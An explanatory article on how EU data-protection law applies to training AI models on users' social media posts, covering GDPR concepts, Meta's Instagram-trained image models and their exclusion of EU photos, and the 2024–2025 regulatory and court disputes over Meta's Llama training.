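# Privacy and data-protection limits on training AI models with users' social media content in the European Union

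## How European data-protection law applies to posts and photos

Several companies that run social networks now train artificial-intelligence models on the large collections of text and images their users have posted. In training, a program works through many examples and adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model can, say, caption a picture or continue a sentence. The main legal limit on using people's posts this way in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) of 2016, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Legislators wrote it without AI training in mind. The European Commission proposed amendments on AI training in November 2025, but the disputes of recent years have been about how the regulation's general rules apply.

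From the end of May 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, intended to train its AI systems on publicly visible posts, photos and comments, including old ones, from adult users in Europe who did not opt out. Malta's data-protection regulator, the Information and Data Protection Commissioner, described the plan to the public in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025).

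The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A platform that trains a model on its own users' posts is the controller of that training. The regulation covers the activities of a company's European establishments even when the training takes place outside the Union, and it also applies to companies outside the Union that offer services to people inside it.

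### Why a public post is still personal data

Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can single them out directly or indirectly, for instance through a name, a location, an online identifier or a feature of their appearance or social life. A photo of a recognisable face meets this definition, and so does a comment posted under a nickname if someone could work out who wrote it.

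The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applies the definition of personal data to AI datasets in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it opened for public comment in July 2026. Scraping means collecting data automatically from websites. Under the draft, personal data include names, pictures and contact details, which identify people directly, and information that anyone could link to a person using means reasonably likely to be available. If a dataset also contains material that isn't about identifiable people, the GDPR applies to the personal part.

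The definition of personal data covers information that is already public. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in December 2008, under the directive that the GDPR later replaced. Two companies, Markkinapörssi and Satamedia, had reused information from public authorities' files, all of which the media had already published. The Court held that the companies were still processing personal data. It reasoned that if publication ended protection, a government could strip people of their rights simply by publishing their data. The legal news service Out-Law News quoted the Court as saying that a general exemption for published information would "largely deprive the directive of its effect". The GDPR kept the directive's broad notions of personal data and processing, so the reasoning still applies. In a joint statement published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada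 (2024), a group of regulators outside Europe also noted that publicly accessible personal data remains subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions.

The GDPR exempts what an individual does in a "purely personal or household activity", which can include sharing holiday pictures with relatives. The exemption does not cover the company that hosts the pictures.

Whether a post was public still matters at later stages of the analysis. It affects what the person could reasonably expect to happen to the post, and it can matter for sensitive data. But the EDPB draft states explicitly that people do not consent to scraping by putting their data on an open web page, and that a website's failure to block scrapers with a robots.txt file (a text file telling automated visitors which pages to avoid) is not consent either.

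### What counts as processing

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which covers any operation on that data. Article 4's examples include collection, organisation, structuring, storage, retrieval, use and erasure. Training a model on social media content involves several such operations.

An outside developer first gathers posts by scraping them from the web, while a platform retrieves them from its own servers as first-party data, meaning data it holds because people use its service. Engineers then remove duplicates, unwanted code and poor material, and arrange the rest in a usable format. The EDPB lists extraction, cleaning, structuring and storing as processing operations. Finally, the training program reads the examples, usually in batches, and adjusts the model in response. Reading a person's post to adjust a model is a "use" of it under the ordinary meaning of that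 word in Article 4, although the article does not mention training by name.

A company therefore needs a legal justification for each of these operations, including building the dataset and training the model. Whether the finished model itself contains personal data is a separate question, which the EDPB addressed in a December 2024 opinion on AI models.

The July 2026 draft covers data acquired from outside sources, not an organisation's own data, though the EDPB notes that data-protection law applies to that data too. The draft's account of the basic concepts holds for both. Its practical advice sometimes fits a scraper better than a platform, because a scraper usually has no contact with the people whose data it takes.

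### The six legal bases

Under Article 6, processing is lawful only if at least one of six legal bases applies. Ireland's regulator gives them in plain words in the Data Protection Commission's *Lawful processing*; in slightly fuller form they are:

- the consent of the person concerned;
- the performance of a contract with that person;
- compliance with a legal obligation;
- the protection of someone's vital interests;
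- a public-interest task, or the use of official powers;
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them.

Most of these legal bases are of little use to a social media company that wants to train a model. No law requires the company to train one, and the training isn't needed to protect anyone's life. The public-interest basis requires a task laid down in EU or national law, which a commercial AI project usually lacks.

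The Court of Justice has read the contract basis narrowly, so users' acceptance of the terms of service is not enough on its own. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a network can rely on the contract only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to a purpose that is integral to what it has promised the user. The case was a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority over combining users' data from different services and websites. A summary by SCL, a society for technology law, says the Court doubted that even personalised content meets this test, though it left the decision to the national court. The case was not about AI, but training a model seems unlikely to meet the test if personalised content may not, since a network can show people their friends' photos without training a model on them.

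The remaining legal bases are consent and legitimate interest. Consent under the GDPR is opt-in. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence or failing to find an opt-out form does not count. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. When judging whether people agreed freely, regulators and courts must consider whether the company made its service conditional on consent to processing that the service did not need.

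Under legitimate interest, by contrast, a company may start using people's data without asking them if it passes a test, and those who disagree have to object.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interest, note that the GDPR does not rank its six legal bases for processing personal data. They warn against treating legitimate interest as a last resort, and equally against choosing it automatically because it seems less demanding. Training without consent is therefore not unlawful for that reason alone. The EDPB thinks consent will seldom be workable for scrapers, because they have no direct relationship with the people concerned. A platform can ask its users for consent on screen, so the practical obstacle is smaller, at least for those users.

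### The three-step test for legitimate interest

The EDPB's final guidelines on legitimate interest, adopted on 10 November 2026, set out three conditions, and a controller must meet all three. First, the controller or a third party must be pursuing a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". Second, processing personal data must be necessary for that interest. The controller cannot rely on this legal basis if it could reasonably achieve the interest just as effectively by means less restrictive of people's rights. Third, the interests or fundamental rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not override the interest pursued. This balancing depends on circumstances including the nature of the interest, the effect of the processing on people, what they could reasonably expect, and any additional measures that limit the impact. Article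 6 calls for particular care where the person is a child. The controller must make and document this assessment before the processing starts.

### Other duties and rights

A valid legal basis is necessary, but a company that has one can still break the law in other ways.

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Where neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, Article 6(4) requires the controller to judge compatibility by considering the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards. This complicates the reuse of old posts. In a notice advising users, Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner described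 the move from social interaction to AI training as a substantial shift which "may not ordinarily be seen to be compatible", but made no finding against Meta.

Data minimisation limits a controller to the personal data necessary for its purpose. Under the EDPB's reading, a developer may train on large volumes of data but must leave out personal data that the model does not need, and should identify that data before collection begins.

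Transparency requires the controller to tell people what it does with their data and why. A platform must inform its users before it uses data collected from them for a new purpose. An organisation that obtained the data elsewhere can sometimes publish a general notice instead, if informing everyone individually would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

Article 21 gives a person the right to object at any time, "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", to processing based on legitimate interest. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. An opt-out form that asks for no reasons and accepts every request therefore goes further than the text of the article requires.

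Under the right to erasure in Article 17, a controller must delete personal data in situations such as a successful objection or unlawful processing. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression.

Article 9 separately prohibits processing special category data, such as data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. A controller relying on legitimate interest therefore also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). For social media content, the most likely exceptions are *explicit* consent and that the person has "manifestly made public" the data.

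### Who enforces the rules

Every member state has at least one independent data-protection regulator, which the GDPR calls a supervisory authority. When a company processes personal data across borders, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead and is the company's sole point of contact for that processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead supervisory authority for Meta, X and LinkedIn.

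A user in Italy who believes that one of these companies is unlawfully training on her photos can complain to the Italian regulator, but if the case concerns users across Europe, the DPC will normally lead the investigation. The DPC must send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the DPC does not accept an objection, the EDPB settles the disagreement with a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. The other regulators can therefore overrule the DPC, but under this procedure only after it has produced a draft.

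Under Article 66, a regulator that sees an urgent need to protect people may, in exceptional circumstances, adopt provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. It can also ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. If the competent regulator has failed to act on an urgent matter, any other regulator may make the same request.

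Besides fining companies, regulators can demand information, issue warnings and reprimands, order a company to change its practices or erase data, and ban processing temporarily or permanently. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal bases or people's rights. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for breaches of many organisational duties, such as record-keeping and security. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how regulators should use fines in relation to their other corrective powers. A ban may be a more immediate threat than a fine to a company in the middle of training a model, because it can halt the work.

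People can also sue a company directly in the national courts, either where it has an establishment or where they live, and can claim compensation for financial or other harm. They may authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or go to court for them, and member states may let such organisations act without an individual's authorisation. People can also challenge a regulator's binding decisions in court, or take it to court if it has not updated them on their complaint within three months. National courts can refer questions about the meaning of the GDPR to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds them.

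In the Meta case, as SCL reported, the Court accepted that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR while examining whether a company has abused a dominant position. People can sue as well as complain to a regulator, so a court in one country can hear a case about a training programme while the Irish regulator is still investigating it.

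## Image models trained on public Instagram photos, 2018 to 2025

By 2018 Facebook (now Meta) was training image-recognition models on billions of public Instagram photos. These research models identified what a picture showed but could not hold a conversation or generate images. The published papers give detailed evidence of how useful a platform's own photos are for training, and those from 2021 onward also show that the company's researchers excluded European photos.

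### Learning from hashtags

In the 2010s, developers of image-recognition software usually trained a network first on ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled photos, and then adapted it to a more specific job with a smaller set of examples. The first stage is called pretraining. ImageNet's standard version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Labelling a much larger collection by hand would have taken a great deal of work.

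Instagram's users had already labelled their own photos, in a rough way, by adding hashtags. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, tested whether those hashtags could replace the hand-made labels. Researchers call this approach weak supervision, because the labels already exist but are unreliable. The procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers chose a set of hashtags. The smallest set had about 1,500, matched to the ImageNet categories. The largest had about 17,000, drawn from the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
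2. They downloaded public Instagram images that carried at least one of the chosen hashtags.
3. They used WordNet to merge hashtags with the same meaning, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos became one label.
4. They discarded all the other hashtags and trained a network to predict the remaining ones from the image alone.
5. They transferred the trained network to other tasks, such as sorting ImageNet photos or identifying bird species, and measured how well it did.

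In the fourth step, the network produces a probability for every hashtag. If a user gave a photo two of the chosen hashtags, the target is one half for each and zero for the others. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its probabilities closer to that target, and repeats this for batches of about 8,000 images. The largest dataset had 3.5 billion images and about 17,000 hashtags. The researchers used 336 graphics processors, and one network took about 22 days to train on that dataset.

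They transferred the networks to new tasks in two ways. In the first, they replaced the final layer and continued training the whole network on the new task. In the second, they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, a stricter test of what the network had learned from Instagram.

The best network, trained on 940 million images with the 1,500 matched hashtags, reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. Training on ImageNet alone gave 79.8%. With the stricter method, a network trained on the 3.5 billion images scored 83.6%.

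Networks trained on Instagram images were better at detecting objects than those trained on ImageNet, but one was worse at locating points on the human body, scoring 65.3% against its ImageNet counterpart's 67.0%. The researchers suspected that training a network to predict hashtags makes it better at identifying what is in a picture but worse at locating it precisely.

Hashtags make poor labels because people add tags that have nothing to do with the picture and omit ones that would describe it. Some tags, such as #party, could also go with almost any picture, whereas #eiffeltower usually goes with one kind of scene. To test how much such errors matter, Mahajan and colleagues replaced some of the hashtags with random ones. Replacing 10% reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% by about two. With enough images, a platform could therefore train on its users' photos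 and tags largely as they were, without paying anyone to check them.

### How accuracy grew with the number of images

The researchers also varied the number of Instagram images from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion. Accuracy rose in a nearly "log-linear" way, with each tenfold increase in images adding about the same number of percentage points. Larger networks gained more from each increase.

The pattern broke down in two situations. On the easier tests, the gains shrank as accuracy approached 100%. On harder versions of ImageNet, with 5,000 and 9,000 categories, the results departed from the pattern between 1 billion and 3.5 billion training images, although no accuracy ceiling was apparent. The researchers thought their networks were too small to absorb that much data.

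On the standard ImageNet test, networks trained with the 1,500 matched hashtags did better than networks trained on twice as many images with a less suitable set of hashtags. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that choosing the right labels may be at least as important as adding images. A large collection still helps, because choosing labels is easier for a company that can search billions of tagged photos.

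### Public visibility as a virtue

Mahajan and colleagues presented the public nature of the photos as a strength of their work. Anyone could browse the images for a given hashtag on Instagram to see what the data looked like. They contrasted the photos with JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images that outsiders could not inspect and whose collection Google had not fully explained.

The researchers were concerned with scientific transparency and acknowledged that other groups could not repeat the experiment, because they could not find out exactly which images had been used or download them in bulk. Instagram users also could not tell from a hashtag page, such as the one for #brownbear, whether their own photos were in the dataset.

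The paper appeared on 2 May 2018, about three weeks before the GDPR began to apply. The earlier data-protection directive, which also covered published information, was still in force. In the main text, the researchers do not discuss data-protection law or describe removing images from particular countries.

### Training without any labels

Hashtag training could use only photos with suitable tags. Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) removed that restriction in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*. Their model, SEER, learned from a billion Instagram images without hashtags, captions or any other labels.

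The method, called self-supervised learning, creates a training task from each photo. The program makes several altered versions of the photo, for instance by cropping it differently, and assigns each version to one of 16,000 groups. It then trains the network to predict one version's group from another version. To do this well, the network has to recognize features that survive the alterations, such as the shape of a dog. The program spreads the images evenly over the groups, because otherwise the network could succeed at the task by putting every image in the same group.

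After further training on ImageNet, SEER reached 84.2% accuracy, one percentage point above the best earlier self-supervised model. The researchers had not filtered the Instagram images or removed duplicates. A platform could therefore use any public photo as training material, including one posted without a description.

A larger version followed a year later, with 10 billion parameters (internal values adjusted during training) instead of 1.3 billion. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) tested this family of models on more than 50 benchmarks in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images Without Supervision*. Two results concern what a company can gain from ordinary people's photos and what those photos can reveal.

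One test measured whether the models represented men's and women's faces equally well. For each photo of a face, the model found the most similar face in a second collection, and the researchers checked whether the two had the same gender label. A network trained with the same self-supervised method on ImageNet was 31 percentage points less accurate for women than for men. The gap was 9 points for a network of the same design trained on Instagram photos, and 2 points for the largest model. Since the first two networks used the same method and design, the data probably explain much of the improvement. The researchers suggested that the diversity of the people and places in the photos was responsible.

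In another test, the researchers trained the models further on about 4.2 million Flickr photos with known locations. The best model then placed 58% of 237 new photos within 200 kilometres of the right spot, compared with about 4% for people. Instagram data contributed little, because a network pretrained on ImageNet with the same method did nearly as well. Still, the result shows that a photo can reveal roughly where someone was, even if they never tagged a location.

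### Leaving European users out

In 2021, Goyal and colleagues described their training data as "random, public, and non-EU images" from Instagram. They gave no reason in that description for excluding EU images. They also reported that the dataset was refreshed every 90 days, without saying why, and that this did not make the model worse. Refreshing the dataset could keep photos that users had since deleted out of later training, but it would not change a model already trained on them.

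In the 2022 paper on the larger model, Goyal and colleagues explained that they had used a billion randomly selected images that were public and "non-EU (to conform to GDPR)". They did not say which GDPR rule they meant. Training without consent is not automatically unlawful under the GDPR, so the phrase is evidence of how the company's researchers handled the legal risk in this project, not of what a regulator or court had required.

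Meta's researchers also left out users from some countries when they returned to training on hashtags the same year. In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained the SWAG models on 3.6 billion public Instagram images and about 27,000 hashtags. The best model reached 88.6% on ImageNet, more than three points above the 2018 record. In a footnote, the researchers explained that they had gathered photos worldwide but excluded those posted "by users from particular countries", because regulations required it. They did not name the countries or the regulations. Given the SEER papers, the EU and the GDPR are the obvious candidates, but there may have been others.

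The SWAG footnote shows that the filter depended on the user. The SEER papers leave unclear whether "non-EU" referred to the account holder's country or to the place where someone took or uploaded the photo.

Goyal and colleagues checked a random sample of 10 million training images for the 2022 SEER paper and found 192 countries represented. The United Nations has 193 member states, 166 of them outside the EU in 2022, so either some images came from EU countries or the researchers counted territories such as Puerto Rico as countries. A filter by account could explain images from EU countries, because tourists from outside the EU post photos from Paris and Rome. The SWAG footnote makes such a filter somewhat more likely, since the same company built both datasets within about a year and the 2021 and SWAG papers share an author, but this is still an inference.

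A filter that excludes accounts based in the EU would keep a Brazilian visitor's photo of a Lisbon street, including any recognisable residents. A filter that excludes photos taken in the EU would remove that photo but keep one that a Portuguese user took in Brazil. Neither would remove all the personal data of people in the EU, because people appear in photos that others post.

Hashtag datasets also gave less weight to Europe through their choice of hashtags, not only by excluding accounts. Singh and colleagues built their list from hashtags used by people in the United States and matched them to WordNet, which is in English. A photo that a user in Madrid had tagged only with #perro, the Spanish word for dog, would probably have been missing from the dataset regardless of the law.

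### DINOv3 and its pool of 17 billion images

The disputes over European users' posts began in 2024, when Meta announced plans to train generative AI on them, six years after the first hashtag paper. Meta continued its research on image recognition during the disputes. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, August 2025) describes a self-supervised model with about 7 billion parameters, which developers can use as a component in systems that detect objects, estimate depth or map forests from satellite images.

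The researchers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already gone through the platform's content moderation. Unlike the SEER team, they curated this pool, using an earlier model to sort the images by visual similarity into a hierarchy of groups, with 200 million small groups at the bottom and 25,000 large ones at the top. They then sampled evenly across the hierarchy so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. This produced a set of 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool. They also added Instagram images that resembled those in selected existing datasets, and some public research datasets, including ImageNet.

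If the pool contained Europeans' photos, the GDPR would have been relevant to all of those photos, including the large majority that the researchers collected and sorted but did not select.

It is unclear whether the DINOv3 training data included images from European users. Siméoni and colleagues do not mention these users in their account of the data. The training-data entry in a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also lists public Instagram posts as the source and names no countries. Earlier papers show that the company knew how to exclude European users and sometimes reported doing so. The omission from the later paper could mean that the practice had ended, or only that nobody thought it worth mentioning again. The publication date does not help much, because the data section does not say when the images were posted or collected. Meta intended to start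 training on European adults' public posts at the end of May 2025, less than three months before the paper appeared, and work on DINOv3 may have begun well before that.

### What leaving out European photos costs

The log-linear pattern from 2018 allows a rough estimate of what a developer loses by having fewer images. Suppose that accuracy is

A(N) = a + b × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of training images, a is a constant, and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. If a developer drops 15% of the images, 0.85N remain, and the loss is

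A(N) − A(0.85N) = b × log₁₀(1/0.85) ≈ 0.07b

The developer loses about 7% of the accuracy that a tenfold increase in data would add. If that increase added 5 points, the loss would be about a third of a point. Both the 15% and the 5 points are hypothetical. By the same formula, doubling the data adds about 30% as much accuracy as a tenfold increase, so the loss is less than a quarter of the gain from doubling.

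The estimate depends on the model and the amount of data. Larger networks gained more from each increase in data, so the same exclusion would reduce their performance more. The formula is also least reliable above a billion images, where Mahajan and colleagues found that the pattern no longer held. SWAG and DINOv3 were both trained on more images than that.

A developer with more images than it needs may be able to exclude those from the European Union and still train on as many. The SEER team needed a billion images and could take them from the rest of the world. Replacing one set of random images with another makes very little difference to results on a general test. When Mahajan and colleagues trained the same network on two different random samples of a billion images, its accuracy on three versions of ImageNet changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Exclusion is more likely to matter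 where suitable images are limited. Only 940 million images were available for the 1,500 matched hashtags in 2018, and the SWAG team collected every public image it could use that had a hashtag on its list.

These calculations treat all images as interchangeable, but European photos are not interchangeable with others when the aim is to recognise European things. Suppose 5% of the images in a test show something specific to Europe, such as a regional dish or a national road sign. If a model trained without European photos is 10 percentage points less accurate on those images and equally accurate on the rest, its average score falls by only half a point, and someone reading only the average would conclude that excluding European photos had hardly mattered.

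Average scores can hide differences between networks. On the standard ImageNet test in 2018, networks trained with the 1,500 matched hashtags did slightly better than those trained with the set of 17,000. On the version with 9,000 categories, those trained with the larger set were about 7 points ahead. Mahajan and colleagues remarked that they would have thought the two kinds of network similar in quality if they had used only the standard test.

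In the DINOv3 paper, Siméoni and colleagues compared a model trained on an unselected pool of Instagram photos with one trained on their selected data. Selection raised accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%, and raised the score on a test of finding photos of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.9. The results show that changing the mix of training photos can affect a specialised score much more than a general one. They do not measure the effect of excluding Europeans' photos, because the experiment did not vary whether Europeans had posted the images.

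The most direct evidence on Europe comes from the SEER models. Goyal and colleagues tested how well these models recognised household objects in about 16,000 photos from 289 homes in 54 countries. The table compares two networks of the same design, one pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos and the other on non-EU Instagram images. Both then received the same additional training. The last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

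| | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after ImageNet pretraining | 54.2% | 65.3% | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy after Instagram pretraining | 66.0% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 11.8 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Share of errors eliminated | 26% | 31% | 30% | 35% |

Europe had the highest accuracy in both cases, even though the second network had learned from images described as non-EU. Europe gained the fewest percentage points, but it also had the least room for improvement, and its gain was the largest as a share of the original errors. The small gain is therefore not clear evidence that excluding EU images reduced accuracy there. The DINOv3 model card, in a copy published by AlphaNeural, also reports a remaining difference between Europe and Africa.

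These results show no sign that excluding EU images made the model worse for Europeans than for others. However, the test could easily miss a smaller or more specific loss. It compares a model trained on Instagram photos with one trained on ImageNet, but isolating the effect would require two models that differed only in whether their training data included EU images. Some of the European homes in the test are outside the EU. The test also covers objects such as stoves, shoes and spices, which people own all over the world, so a model can learn to recognise them from photos taken elsewhere.

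## The disputes over European users' posts, 2024 to 2026

Meta's image researchers had left European users' photos out of several datasets, but in March 2024 the company told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to train its large language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults across Europe (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). Training began in May 2025, after a pause of nearly a year and a failed attempt to stop it in court.

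### Meta's first attempt, 2024

The model was Llama, which runs Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. In June 2024 the chatbot was already available in the United States and 13 other countries, but not in Europe, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*.

At first the DPC appeared satisfied with the plan. It told Euronews (2024) around the end of May that Meta had delayed the launch because of the regulator's enquiries, had addressed them, and was giving users four weeks' notice. Meta then notified users by email that a new privacy policy would take effect on 26 June. In *AI hot mess*, a critical history of the dispute, the German law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025) writes that the emails were cryptic and that people learned about the AI training only if they followed the links. Users could object through a form, but it was so hard to find that media outlets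 and content creators published step-by-step instructions.

On 6 June the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints with regulators in 11 countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). The Norwegian Consumer Council joined the complaint there. noyb asked for temporary bans under the Article 66 urgency procedure because it understood that users could not have their data removed once training had begun (noyb, 2024). Two days before the complaints, Norway's regulator had written that the legality of Meta's approach was "doubtful".

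The new policy, as noyb read it, covered nearly everything Meta had collected since 2007, including private images and data from dormant accounts, and exempted only chats between individuals. Meta replied on 10 June that it would use only public content and would not train Llama on posts by minors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a privacy policy can permit more than a company intends to do. But users relying only on the policy could not have known what limits Meta intended to observe.

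In its complaints, noyb also said that Meta had previously claimed it could not distinguish the data of users in the EU and EEA from other users' data. Yet since 2021, Meta's image researchers had reported training on "non-EU" Instagram photos. Their research suggests that Meta could have excluded at least some European posts, although filtering one set of public photos may be much easier than separating Europeans' data throughout the company's systems.

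A few days after its reply, Meta announced that the DPC had asked it to delay the training, and expressed disappointment. The request was not an order, and the law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the postponement voluntary. The DPC likewise says that Meta informed it of "plans to pause".

It is not clear why the DPC changed its mind within about two weeks of describing its enquiries as addressed. In its 2025 account, it says it identified problems and raised them with Meta, but does not mention the complaints. The timing suggests that the complaints, or doubts among other regulators, played some part. The timing also counts somewhat against noyb's allegation, based on unspecified reports, that Meta's plan rested on a "deal" with the DPC, since any such understanding did not last long.

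### The restart in April 2025

In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models and the GDPR, hoping for a single position across Europe. The EDPB issued the opinion in December, and the DPC described it as general criteria for regulators to use when they assess a company's training. Meta went further in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, writing that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The criteria could help Meta defend its plan, but the opinion was not a ruling on that plan.

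Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would go ahead with training, starting on 27 May. One of the two kinds of data covered by the announcement was content that adults in the EU had made public. The Cologne judgment, in the copy published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, mentions profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups. In its notice to users, which a court in Schleswig-Holstein later quoted, Meta said it would use all the public information they had shared "since you created your account", in the English translation from PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site.

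The second kind was people's exchanges with Meta AI, such as questions to the chatbot, which had become available in the EU a month earlier. Pesch points out that the June 2024 plan had not included these exchanges. She also found that the privacy policy in force from 27 May referred to training on information from third parties, which Meta's announcements had not mentioned.

Meta notified users in the apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. It promised to honour new objections and those it had received during its first attempt in 2024, so users who had already objected did not need to do so again.

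Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April. On 12 May it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for a provisional ban, arguing that Meta had no legal basis under the GDPR. It also argued that putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set would violate the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how designated large platforms combine personal data from different services. Two days later noyb announced its own cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop or face legal action, and said it was considering a Europe-wide class action.

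### What the DPC said in May 2025

The DPC published its statement on 21 May, the night before the hearing in Cologne. It said it had reviewed Meta's new proposal, gathered comments from the other regulators and made recommendations. It also said Meta had responded with "significant measures and improvements", including clearer notices, an easier objection form and filtering of the data. The DPC required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

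In its statement, the DPC lists improvements and promises to keep monitoring, but it does not find the training lawful or cite any article of the GDPR. Commentators nevertheless treated the statement as approval. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called it a "positive decision", and Pesch summarises it as saying that Meta could lawfully train if it took certain measures.

Because the DPC had not issued a draft decision, the other regulators could comment on Meta's proposal but could not take a disagreement to the EDPB through the ordinary procedure. Their remaining option was the urgency procedure, which one regulator tried the next day.

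### Cologne and Hamburg, 22 to 27 May 2025

The Cologne court heard the case in expedited proceedings, in which judges quickly review limited evidence and decide only whether to impose a provisional ban. Pesch based her account of the hearing on its minutes and on what two attendees told her. One was involved on the consumer association's side and the other was an independent observer. They said that the hearing lasted six hours, with about three spent on the DMA, and that the court indicated it would probably have to follow the DPC's assessment. Pesch says their accounts were consistent with each other, but the three-page official minutes do not record the discussion.

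Thomas Fuchs, the data-protection commissioner of Hamburg, where Meta has its German office, was among those who addressed the court. In July 2024 his authority had published a discussion paper arguing that language models do not themselves contain personal data. According to Pesch's sources, he abandoned that view at the hearing, raised serious concerns about Meta's plan and announced an urgency procedure to stop the training in Germany.

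According to *Urgent decision*, a report by the German technology news site heise, Fuchs also thought that Meta could lawfully process what users had posted after mid-2024, by which time it had told them about its plans. He therefore presumably objected mainly to the use of older posts, which people had published without any reason to expect that Meta would train AI on them.

On 23 May the court rejected the application, finding after its summary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and did not appear to be breaking the DMA. It published the full judgment on 27 May. Meta began training the same day, and Fuchs dropped the Hamburg urgency procedure after five days, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

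The consumer association could not appeal against the ruling, but it could still bring main proceedings, in which a court would examine the evidence in full. The association said it would consider this, according to *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. The Cologne judgment allowed training to start without finally settling whether it was lawful. The judgment still had a large practical effect, because Fuchs cited it as a reason for not taking further action, and a later victory for the association could not have stopped Meta from training on the data in the meantime.

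The DPC's position seems to have influenced the court similarly. Pesch objects that the judges gave too much weight to a one-page press release without legal reasoning. The judges noted that the DPC had not prohibited the training "yet" and wanted to observe its consequences first. The court thus treated the DPC's decision to wait as one of its reasons for letting Meta proceed, and Hamburg then used the court's ruling as one of its reasons for not acting.

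### After training began

A month later, a second organisation, the Dutch foundation Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), went to court in Germany. On 27 June 2025 it applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein for a provisional ban. The court held a hearing on 5 August and dismissed the application a week later. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives lack of urgency as the reason. SOMI had applied more than ten weeks after Meta's announcement and a month after training had started. The court rejected the application as inadmissible, so its judgment is not a second endorsement of the training.

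Pesch's sources also reported hearing in the Cologne courtroom that the DPC did not plan to open proceedings over possible violations before October 2025, when Meta's report on its safeguards was due. The DPC had not promised in its May statement to publish the report, so users and consumer groups had to rely on the regulator to judge whether the safeguards worked.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) later explained this way of working in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. The report defines "supervision" as monitoring and consultation outside complaints and formal inquiries. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the DPC before launching it in Europe, so that the DPC can influence its design. The number of these AI discussions grew considerably over the period, partly because of generative AI.

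This approach achieved some results in Meta's case, including a pause, a longer notice period and a better objection form. A formal inquiry might have taken years to produce any of them. However, supervision does not end in a decision with published reasons, so outsiders can see what the company changed but have no ruling on whether the changes were enough.

### X and LinkedIn

X, formerly Twitter, gave its users less warning than Meta did. Pesch writes that X let xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, train its Grok model on users' posts by default, and that users learned of this mainly from another user's viral post. On 12 August 2024 noyb filed complaints against X in eight European countries, accusing it of "unlawfully" feeding users' personal data into its AI without their consent, according to AFP's report in Fortune, *Elon Musk's X hit with EU privacy complaints in 8 countries* (2024).

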